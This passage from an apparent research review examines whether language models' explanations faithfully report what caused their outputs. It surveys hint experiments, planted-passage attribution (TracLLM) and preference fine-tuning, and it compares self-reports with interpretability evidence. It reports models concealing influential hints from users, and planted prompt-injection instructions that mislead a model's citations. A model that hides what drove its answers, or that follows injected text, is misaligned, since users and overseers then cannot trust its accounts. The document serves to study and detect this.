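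Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, studied how to trace an output back to the text responsible, such as the Reddit joke that led a search assistant to tell a user to add glue to pizza sauce. They planted malicious passages in long prompts, using 13 kinds of attack, and tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They compared gradients, occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and their own method with asking the model to cite the passages that supported its output.

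To find K passages without scoring hundreds one by one, TracLLM divides the prompt into 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it found 89% of the passages planted by one attack. It outperformed both the model's own citations and the existing attribution methods.

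This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods, and the self-explanation did worse. But asking which passages *support* an output is different from asking which ones caused it. If a planted instruction tells the model to give a certain date, and an article in the same prompt contains that date, a model asked which passages support its answer is correct to cite the article, even if the instruction caused the answer.

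Wang and colleagues also found that planted passages could mislead the models' citations by including instructions about what to cite. The text under investigation can therefore influence the self-explanation directly, a weakness that attribution methods don't share. To mislead LIME or SHAP in the way that Slack and colleagues did, an attacker needs control of the model.

Backdoors, triggers that an attacker trains into a model, would allow a cleaner test because they come closest to Bastings and colleagues' design. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that language models' explanations differed markedly between inputs with and without a trigger. The difference could help a monitor detect that something is wrong, but an explanation can change without naming the trigger.

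### Hints that change the answer

Most of the evidence about self-explanations comes from experiments that put hints in prompts. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, finds the cases where the hint changed the answer, and counts how often the model mentions the hint. The method requires no training, so researchers can test closed commercial systems.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested an answer to the models, or gave them worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Both shortcuts changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the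 cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated this with the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

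These figures depend on the counting method. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) searched responses for a list of words and phrases that included "observe" and "note that", which a model might easily write without referring to the hint.

The studies also measure reasoning that the model writes *before* its answer, which isn't the same as an explanation it gives afterwards. In Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.8% of influenced cases had a mention of the hint in the model's reasoning, but only 32.8% had one in the visible answer. If the two were independent, about 4% of cases should mention the hint only in the answer:

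$$(1 - 0.878) \times 0.328 \approx 0.04$$

The actual figure was 0.5%. So when the two differed, the omission was almost always in the text that users read.

Explanations requested afterwards can be even less informative. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this made Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen its answer. For three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and for the fourth, 6.4% did.

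The question ended with the word "Because", for the model to continue. That may encourage the model to argue for the option instead of explaining where its answer came from. But people ask models for reasons in much the same way, so the omission would occur in ordinary use too.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of the hint's effect, for example by making the other options less likely. An auditor could learn something from such reasoning, but not that there had been a hint.

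### Scoring false mentions as well as omissions

A model that credits every hint would get a perfect score in most of these studies, because they look only at cases where the hint changed the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore use the correlation between whether an inserted word or phrase changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. With two yes-or-no variables, this is

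$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

True positives (TP) are cases where the insertion changed the decision and the model mentioned the insertion. False negatives (FN) are cases where the insertion changed the decision but the model didn't mention it. False positives (FP) are cases where the model mentioned the insertion but the decision didn't change, and true negatives (TN) are cases where neither happened.

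If an insertion changes 20 of 100 decisions and the model mentions it in ten of those, the mention rate is 50%. With false mentions in eight of the other 80 decisions, the correlation between mentions and changed decisions is 0.42. With false mentions in 40 of the 80, the correlation is zero, because the model mentions the insertion equally often whether or not it changed the decision.

Before training, the correlation was close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Cheah and colleagues first trained the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation for these predictions rose above 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the influential insertions in their explanations. Rewarding the models for accurate mentions raised the correlation for the explanations to as much as 0.664.

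### Results for current models

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models, some released in September 2026, in a similar way. Users suggested right or wrong answers to 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The prompt told the model to end its response with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

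To decide whether a suggestion influenced a model's answer, Zhou and colleagues asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the suggested answer came up in at least three of those runs, or if the model hadn't given that answer even with the suggestion. They dropped the remaining cases.

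| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a non-influential suggestion | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 207 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 191 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 184 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 225 |

Newer models are therefore not reliably better at saying when they followed a suggestion. Wrong suggestions change their answers less often, in at most 12% of cases for any frontier model. But when Claude Opus 5.5 followed a suggestion, it said so only about one time in ten, even though the prompt asked it to.

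The two columns of percentages also show how informative each model's statement is. The odds that a suggestion mattered rise about fivefold when Claude Opus 5.5 credits it and fall by only about 8% when it doesn't. A mention by GPT-5 mini raises the odds by about 9%, so it is almost no evidence that the suggestion mattered.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final line to match the measured influence. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on a smaller set of trivia questions, and on the full set all four trained models scored higher than every frontier model. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead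 gave a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but left the final line at 0.50.

A model could score well on this test without observing its own reasoning. Models rarely choose a wrong answer that a user suggests unless the suggestion influenced them, so a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without any information from inside the model. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that matched the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50. Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on these answers, so it had learned more than the rule. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on them.

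### When the shortcut and the content both suffice

In Bastings and colleagues' test texts, the label is random, so the planted token agrees with the review about half the time. Suppose a classifier reads the review "#1 superb film", and its rule is to output 1 (positive) if the text contains "#1" or "superb" and 0 otherwise.

As with the repeated "great" in "Great cast, great script", occlusion gives both #1 and "superb" a score of 1 − 1 = 0, because each keeps the output at 1 without the other. For the Shapley value, #1 adds 1 if it comes before "superb" and nothing if it comes after:

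$$\phi_{\#1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

"Superb" also gets one half. A self-explanation that the review is positive because of "superb" names a real sufficient cause but omits the shortcut.

Deletion tests can't distinguish this explanation from one that names only #1. Both have a comprehensiveness of 0 and a perfect sufficiency of 0, while an explanation that names both tokens has a comprehensiveness of 1.

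Making the shortcut conflict with the content solves this. If the classifier labels "#1 dreadful film" positive but "dreadful film" negative, occlusion gives #1 the full score of 1. An explanation that omits #1 is then clearly unfaithful, since nothing else in the review supports a positive label. Bastings and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and the results were very similar. Hint studies create the same conflict when the hinted answer is wrong.

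A conflict shows that the model relies on the shortcut in that review, but it doesn't show what the model relied on in "#1 superb film", where removing either cause alone doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues' results include many such cases. In 48 of the 50 false mentions they examined from their trained Qwen3-8B, the model credited information but would have given the same answer without it. Their definition counts these mentions as errors, although they acknowledge that a suggestion can reinforce an answer without changing it. A different definition of influence would count some of these mentions as correct.

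Shapley values avoid the double zero but lose other information. Compare the classifier above with one that requires both tokens for a positive label:

| Rule | Occlusion score of each token | Output with one token alone | Shapley value of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either token suffices | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both tokens are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley values are identical, so they can't tell a reader whether removing the shortcut would fix the decision. An interaction score for tokens a and b can:

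$$f(a,b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\varnothing)$$

This is −1 if either token suffices and +1 if both are needed. Wang and colleagues instead adjust Shapley values by averaging only the largest fifth of a passage's contributions across orders. Each score here would rise from one half to 1, which makes both causes easier to find but still doesn't distinguish the two rules.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested whether attribution can recover such rules from models that return only probabilities, using 86 cases with planted triggers that worked alone or in combination. When either of two triggers sufficed, Shapley estimates recovered the interaction in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases when based on probabilities and in 89.3% to 100% when based on log-odds. A probability near 1 has little room to rise, but going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log-odds from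 4.6 to 6.9. Because these models write no text, the study couldn't test self-explanations.

### From planted cues to natural ones

How often a model's explanations mention an artificial cue can depend on the kind of cue, so a single mention rate means little unless the cue is specified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations credited only 8% of influential user suggestions, but when Zhou and colleagues put an answer key in the system prompt, they credited the key in 92% of influential cases and never did so falsely. GPT-5's explanations credited 16% of influential suggestions but didn't mention the answer key in any of the eight cases where it influenced the answer.

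Training transfers unevenly too. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on answers from a search tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to nothing. Training on four kinds of information raised balanced accuracy on search results to 0.84 and helped with longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, but it barely helped with notes in the system prompt.

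Natural cues differ from planted ones in ways that could make either kind of explanation more or less accurate. A planted token such as #1 has no meaning apart from its label, and BERT learned it only from the synthetic examples, which may make the token's gradient unusually large. Self-explanations may miss planted tokens more often than natural cues, because a model that imitates people would cite a rating but not #1.

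Researchers can also measure the effects of natural cues. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the causal effect of each concept in a question with the effect implied by how often the model's explanations cite it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points to work that used pairs of altered inputs to find biases in hiring, loan approval and university admissions that the models' explanations left out. So explanations can omit natural cues as well as artificial hints. But changing an applicant's background in a realistic way often changes other things in the application, so the true cause is less certain than with a planted token.

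The ratings in IMDB reviews are a compromise, because they occur naturally and an experimenter can change "3 out of 10" to "9 out of 10" without changing anything else in the review. If the model's label then changes, the edit to the rating caused it. Swapping an actor's name would be a harder test of a self-explanation, since few people would give the name as their reason for calling a review positive.

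## Planted preferences as a known answer

A planted word cue tests only whether a model's explanation mentions the cue. Most decisions involve several considerations, and a self-explanation can also be wrong about how much each one counted, or in which direction. To test this, researchers train a model to choose between products according to hidden numerical weights and then ask it to state the weights.

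### Choices that follow hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, introduced this design with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They set up 100 hypothetical agents, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

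$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here x_i is the option's value on attribute i, ω_i is the agent's weight for that attribute, and min and max are the ends of the attribute's range. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 5,000 of these choices, 50 per agent. The training data never included the weights.

In one of their prompts, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The table uses those two options, with weights and ranges invented for illustration.

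| Attribute | Option A | Option B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.66 | −60 | +39 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.15 | 80 | +12 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 30 | +12 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.40 | −90 | −36 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 0.20 | 10 | +2 |

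The contributions add up to +29, so Bourne chooses A. With these weights he likes weak, noisy vacuums with short hoses, which a model couldn't guess from ordinary tastes.

The hose has the largest weight, but it counted against A. Low suction power influenced the choice most. A model could therefore state its weights perfectly without explaining this decision, which also depends on how far the two options differ on each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can state their general priorities, which is a different task from explaining a single choice.

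### Recovering the weights from a model's choices

A fine-tuned model may not have learned the planted weights exactly, so the experimenters had to estimate the weights it really used. They did this with a logistic regression on its choices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i d_i}}, \qquad d_i = \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

The values of the two options are a_i and b_i, and d_i is the difference between them, listed in the fourth column of the table. The regression finds the weights β_i that make the model's choices most likely.

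A single choice reveals little about the weights, because a model whose only preference was for weak suction would also choose A. But if both vacuums had the same suction power, the total would fall to −10 and Bourne would choose B, while the other model would have no preference. Each further pair rules out more combinations of weights. Plunkett and colleagues collected 50 new choices per agent.

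For the stated weights, the model saw a pair of options and was told to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. Ten such reports were averaged for each agent. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
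|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and recovered weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Stated weights and recovered weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights stated by the model before fine-tuning and weights recovered after it | 0.10 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.54 can coexist with serious errors. Suppose a model used the weights in the vacuum example but reported them as −40, 40, 60, 30 and 60. The correlation would be 0.55, even though the model reported the wrong sign for its strongest preference, the short hose, and greatly overstated the weight it gave filtration.

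The last row of the table is a control for common-sense guessing. Fine-tuning didn't fully replace the models' ordinary preferences, and a model could guess whatever remained of them without knowing anything about itself. Plunkett and colleagues therefore also gave the reporting prompts to the original models. The original models' answers barely matched the weights that the fine-tuned models used, so common-sense guessing can't explain the correlations of 0.50 and 0.54.

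Because the experimenters know the planted weights, they can also put an upper bound on how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the regression. The recovered weights correlate with the planted ones at 0.84. If the regression's errors are random, the recovered weights must correlate at least as well with the weights GPT-4o really used, so a perfect report would have scored at least 0.84. Correcting for the worst case raises GPT-4o's result from 0.54 to 0.64, so most of the inaccuracy is in the reports. Few of the attribution methods in earlier comparisons allow a check like this.

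A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents left out of that round.

The separate conversations make the test cleaner but less like ordinary use, where people ask about an answer the model has just given.

### Regression when nobody planted the weights

Researchers can also fit a regression to preferences that a model already has. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) did this with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model named its choice and the most important attribute in the same reply.

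Freedman and Toni multiplied each recovered weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, as in the last column of the vacuum table, which gave them a reference for each decision. The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. In 61.0% of cases, the models named the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice. A model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its chosen option would do so at least a third of the time, because at most three of the four could favour it.

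The model and the regression disagreed in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were similar, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

There were no planted weights to settle the disagreements, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the regression identified another, and removed each of the two in turn. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the model's changed it in 36%. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 60% and 31%. The choice therefore depended more often on the regression's attribute than on the model's, though a single choice could depend on both.

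A regression of this kind, like a list of word scores, assumes that the effects of separate features add together. If a model tolerated noise only when suction was strong, a self-explanation that correctly stated this rule would look wrong when compared with the regression. Planted preferences avoid this problem because experimenters design them to be additive, but this also makes them simpler than many real decisions.

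### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

If GPT-4o correctly states its weights for Macbeth's condos, the report may come from the same numbers that guide its choices. Or fine-tuning may have separately taught the model how to choose for Macbeth and a fact about what Macbeth likes, and the report may come from that fact alone.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second possibility "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* and include the 2025 experiment among those that could be open to it. They compare it to a person who correctly guesses that they are using a mental shortcut because they have read that people generally do, without noticing themselves using it. They argue that stored self-knowledge of this kind may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a correct fact for every one.

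Fictional characters make the problem worse, because a language model learns a great deal about what characters like without having to examine itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider Plunkett and colleagues' result the most carefully controlled positive finding in this literature, but they agree with Plunkett and colleagues that the models may have retrieved a stored description.

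Causal bypassing does occur in a simpler task. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal values such as the activation of a single neuron. Llama-3.2-1B's reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a different value, the reports often did not match the new value, and for neurons in late layers they were mostly no better than chance. The model had learned to predict the activation from other information correlated with it. Including replaced values in training fixed most of the problem.

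### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the model for the cause of accurate reports. They repeated the 2025 design with open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The training data again contained only choices.

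The researchers saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices matched the planted weights well, with an average correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights recovered from its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The slightly better choices can't explain such a large improvement in the reports. If the stated weights had matched the planted ones no better than before, the improvement in choices would have raised the second correlation only from 0.25 to about 0.28.

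So two versions of a model can behave in almost the same way but differ greatly in how well they describe that behaviour. Good performance on a task is therefore no evidence that a model can explain how it does the task.

The smaller models, with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, also learned to choose well, reaching about 0.9, but their reports didn't become accurate. Before training, the reports of all the models except the smallest were more accurate than chance, and accuracy was higher in the larger models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training then replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones. With the standard training settings, only the 32B model's reports began to regain their original accuracy.

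The 4B and 8B models ended up with clearly negative correlations. If a model's reports were unrelated to its preferences, the correlation would be around zero. A negative correlation means that the model tended to report low weights for the attributes it favored and high weights for those it disfavored. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they speculate that these models store the new preferences only in later layers, in a form that distorts their reports.

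Experiments on the 14B model fit this idea. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. When they trained only later layers, the correlation was around zero or negative. In the 32B model, removing the adapter layer by layer suggested that the accurate version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. The researchers hypothesize that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

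The jump from 0.25 to 0.83 may not be typical. It comes from a training run that used the best of 15 random combinations of settings, judged by the average of the two correlations after 2,000 steps. In a similar search with Google's Gemma-4, only some runs of the 31B version produced both good choices and accurate reports. In the other runs with good choices, the correlation for the reports was 0.3 or less. When the Qwen3 model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The early version may therefore have had usable information about its preferences that it couldn't report without reasoning first.

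### Whether deciding and reporting share a cause

To find out whether accurate reports come from the same source as the choices, Atkinson and colleagues compared many pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data. One sat on top of the 1,000-step version of the 32B model, and the other on top of the 3,000-step version. The researchers kept 32 pairs that passed three filters:

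- The stated weights correlated with the recovered weights below 0.3 for the early adapter and above 0.9 for the late one.
- At least 90% of each adapter's reports were in a readable format.
- Both adapters' choices matched the planted weights at 0.9 or better.

Atkinson and colleagues call the late adapters "faithful" and the early ones "unfaithful", but these labels refer only to whether the reports match the behaviour. The comparison is meant to determine whether the reports have the right cause.

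The direct way to find which parts of a model cause an output is activation patching, which replaces one internal value with its value from another run and checks whether the output changes. Testing every part of an adapter like this would take a huge number of runs. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts at once. Here, the researchers raised the adapter's strength β from off to on in K = 7 steps. At each step they measured L(β), the gap between the model's output probabilities and those it gives with the adapter fully on. Leaving out the sum over positions in the text, the score of component s is

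$$a_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_s^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial L(\beta_k)}{\partial \hat\delta_s}$$

where δ_s is what the component adds to the model's internal values at full strength, and δ̂_s is the same quantity scaled by β. This is integrated gradients applied to the adapter's components instead of to input words.

Each adapter gets two lists of scores, one for deciding, where the output is the choice between A and B, and one for reporting, where the output is the digits of the stated weights. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how much the two tasks depend on the same components. If an adapter stored one copy of a character's preferences for deciding and another elsewhere for reporting, the similarity would be near zero, even if both copies were correct.

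| | Accurate reports | Inaccurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for deciding (of 64) | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reporting (of 64) | 38 | 38 |

The difference of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.36. In the adapters with accurate reports, deciding and reporting relied most on the same layer. In the others, deciding relied most on a later layer than reporting did, which fits the hypothesis that their preferences are stored too late.

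Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the adapter on the other task. The adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of their full effect. So the components that mattered for choosing also helped produce the report, and vice versa.

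None of the agreement studies can supply this kind of evidence. When a self-explanation matches an external attribution method, this may be a coincidence, or the model may have learned the right description separately from the behaviour. Evidence of a shared internal cause makes both less likely. The comparison also works without anyone reading the reports, so it could in principle apply to statements that people can't check.

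But a shared cause doesn't make a report correct. A model could draw on its stored preferences but reverse every sign in its report, and the similarity could still be high. Low similarity doesn't prove a report wrong either. Scores for adapters with accurate and inaccurate reports overlap, and if they are normally distributed, about one in six adapters with accurate reports would score below the average for inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of these adapters may report accurately without using the preferences that they use to decide. The method can therefore distinguish groups of adapters, but it can't yet confirm that a single model's reports are accurate.

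The filters exaggerate the contrast by leaving out pairs in the middle, but they don't create it. With ten randomly chosen pairs and no filters, the difference was still 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.33).

A more serious problem is that every adapter with accurate reports was applied to the 3,000-step version of the model, and every adapter with inaccurate reports was applied to the 1,000-step version. Longer training could have increased the similarity for reasons unrelated to the reports. Atkinson and colleagues' data include a comparison within the 1,000-step version, which avoids this problem. That version reported some of its 100 characters' preferences much more accurately than others. Across the characters, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was positive but only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

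## Self-explanations compared with evidence from inside the model

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59, and explains that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Attribution scores for the digits can't test this explanation. The sum depends on all four digits however the model adds them, so any two ways of adding that always produce the same sums get the same scores. To find out whether the model carried a 1, a researcher has to examine the model's internal steps between the question and the answer.

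Atkinson and colleagues checked whether a model used the same internal components for choosing and reporting, without considering what those components represent. Other researchers try to identify the concepts a model uses to reach an answer and compare those concepts with the content of its explanation.

### Activation patching

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying models from the inside, describe this vector as a shared memory. Researchers can apply activation patching to any part of it. To test whether a model works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names the state capital, a researcher could proceed as follows:

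1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and record its internal values. It answers "Austin".
2. Run it on the same sentence with "Oakland", and record the values again. It answers "Sacramento".
3. Repeat the Dallas run, but replace one component's value with its value from the Oakland run.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".
5. Do the same for every other component.

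If L is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", the effect of a component is

$$L(\text{Dallas}) - L(\text{Dallas, with } h \leftarrow h_{\text{Oakland}})$$

where h is the component's value.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account also has to cover combinations of components, because components can interact. If two components both carry the information that Dallas is in Texas, patching either one alone may change nothing, just as deleting one "great" leaves the other. Testing every combination of n components takes 2^n runs, which is more than a billion for 30 components.

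Attribution patching estimates the effect of a single component from a gradient:

$$(h_{\text{Dallas}} - h_{\text{Oakland}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

This method applies gradient times input to the model's internal values instead of to words, and it has the same weakness. Arora and colleagues warn that it can miss components that affect the output.

### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that a component matters without revealing what it represents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one doesn't help much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic to deal with this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method has six steps:

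1. Train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each position separately. It uses features, artificial neurons that are rarely active and often stand for one recognisable concept. Haiku's replacement had 30 million.
2. Label the features by reading texts in which they are active.
3. Run the replacement on a prompt. Add an error term wherever its values differ from the original model's, and copy the original's attention weights.
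4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
6. Group similar features by hand, then change them in the original model to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

The contribution in step 4 is the activity a of the earlier feature s multiplied by the weight w of its connection to the later feature t:

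$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The contributions to a feature add up to its activity if their total passes a threshold. Suppose "say Austin" receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.5 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from error terms. Its activity is 2.0, and the 15% that comes from error terms is unexplained because the graph has no inputs to them.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If Haiku explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would describe a step it took but leave out the shortcut.

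### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Haiku worked out the sum along two parallel paths. One path estimated its size. Features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gave a final 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

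When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also computed an attribution graph for the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features as when Haiku was given only the sum, so the conversational format had not changed its method.

The explanation is right that Haiku combined the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But according to the graph, the 9 in 95 came from an estimate of the whole sum, not from adding the tens and a carried 1.

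Lindsey and colleagues found that the addition-table feature is also active in texts that never mention addition, such as a table of astronomical measurements in which the model has to add about 39 minutes to a start time ending in 6. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Haiku predict the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

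This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. Replacing the feature with one for 1 + 2 in the original sum would distinguish the two explanations. A model that carries would have no 1 to carry and would answer 83, whereas a model with a separate estimate near 92 would answer 93.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through a separate process that may produce a different method. Randl and colleagues suspected the same kind of imitation in sentiment analysis, where an imitated explanation could still pass a masking test. The imitation is visible in the addition case because the model's method differs from the usual human one.

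However, this example is only one explanation of one sum, from a model that is now two years old. It shows that a fluent explanation can misdescribe a correct calculation, but not how often this happens.

### A diagnosis that matched the explanation

In another case from the same paper, the self-explanation matches the internal evidence better. A prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

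The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, so input attribution could not have scored it. But features for the condition were active before Haiku answered. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the other diagnosis it had represented, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Its explanation therefore named an intermediate step that affected the answer.

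For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, and its rationale mentioned both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome. Features for both conditions were active. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the attribution graph whether Haiku had considered which condition made chest pain more likely, so they could confirm the concepts in the explanation but not the reasoning that connected them.

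### Testing the concepts an explanation names

These case studies required a lot of interpretation by hand. Bhan and colleagues automated a similar comparison in NeuroFaith and ran it on thousands of explanations from Gemma-2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and Mistral-7B, all open-weight models from 2024. One task used questions with an unstated link, such as the director in the question about the film *Persona*. The test works as follows:

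1. After the model answers and explains its answer, a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the link that the explanation names.
2. A method called Patchscopes copies an internal vector from the original run into a new prompt that asks what it stands for, and the model describes it. For Gemma, Bhan and colleagues decoded vectors from seven of the earlier layers, twice each, at the last token of the film's title.
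3. The explanation counts as faithful if the link appears in at least one of these descriptions.

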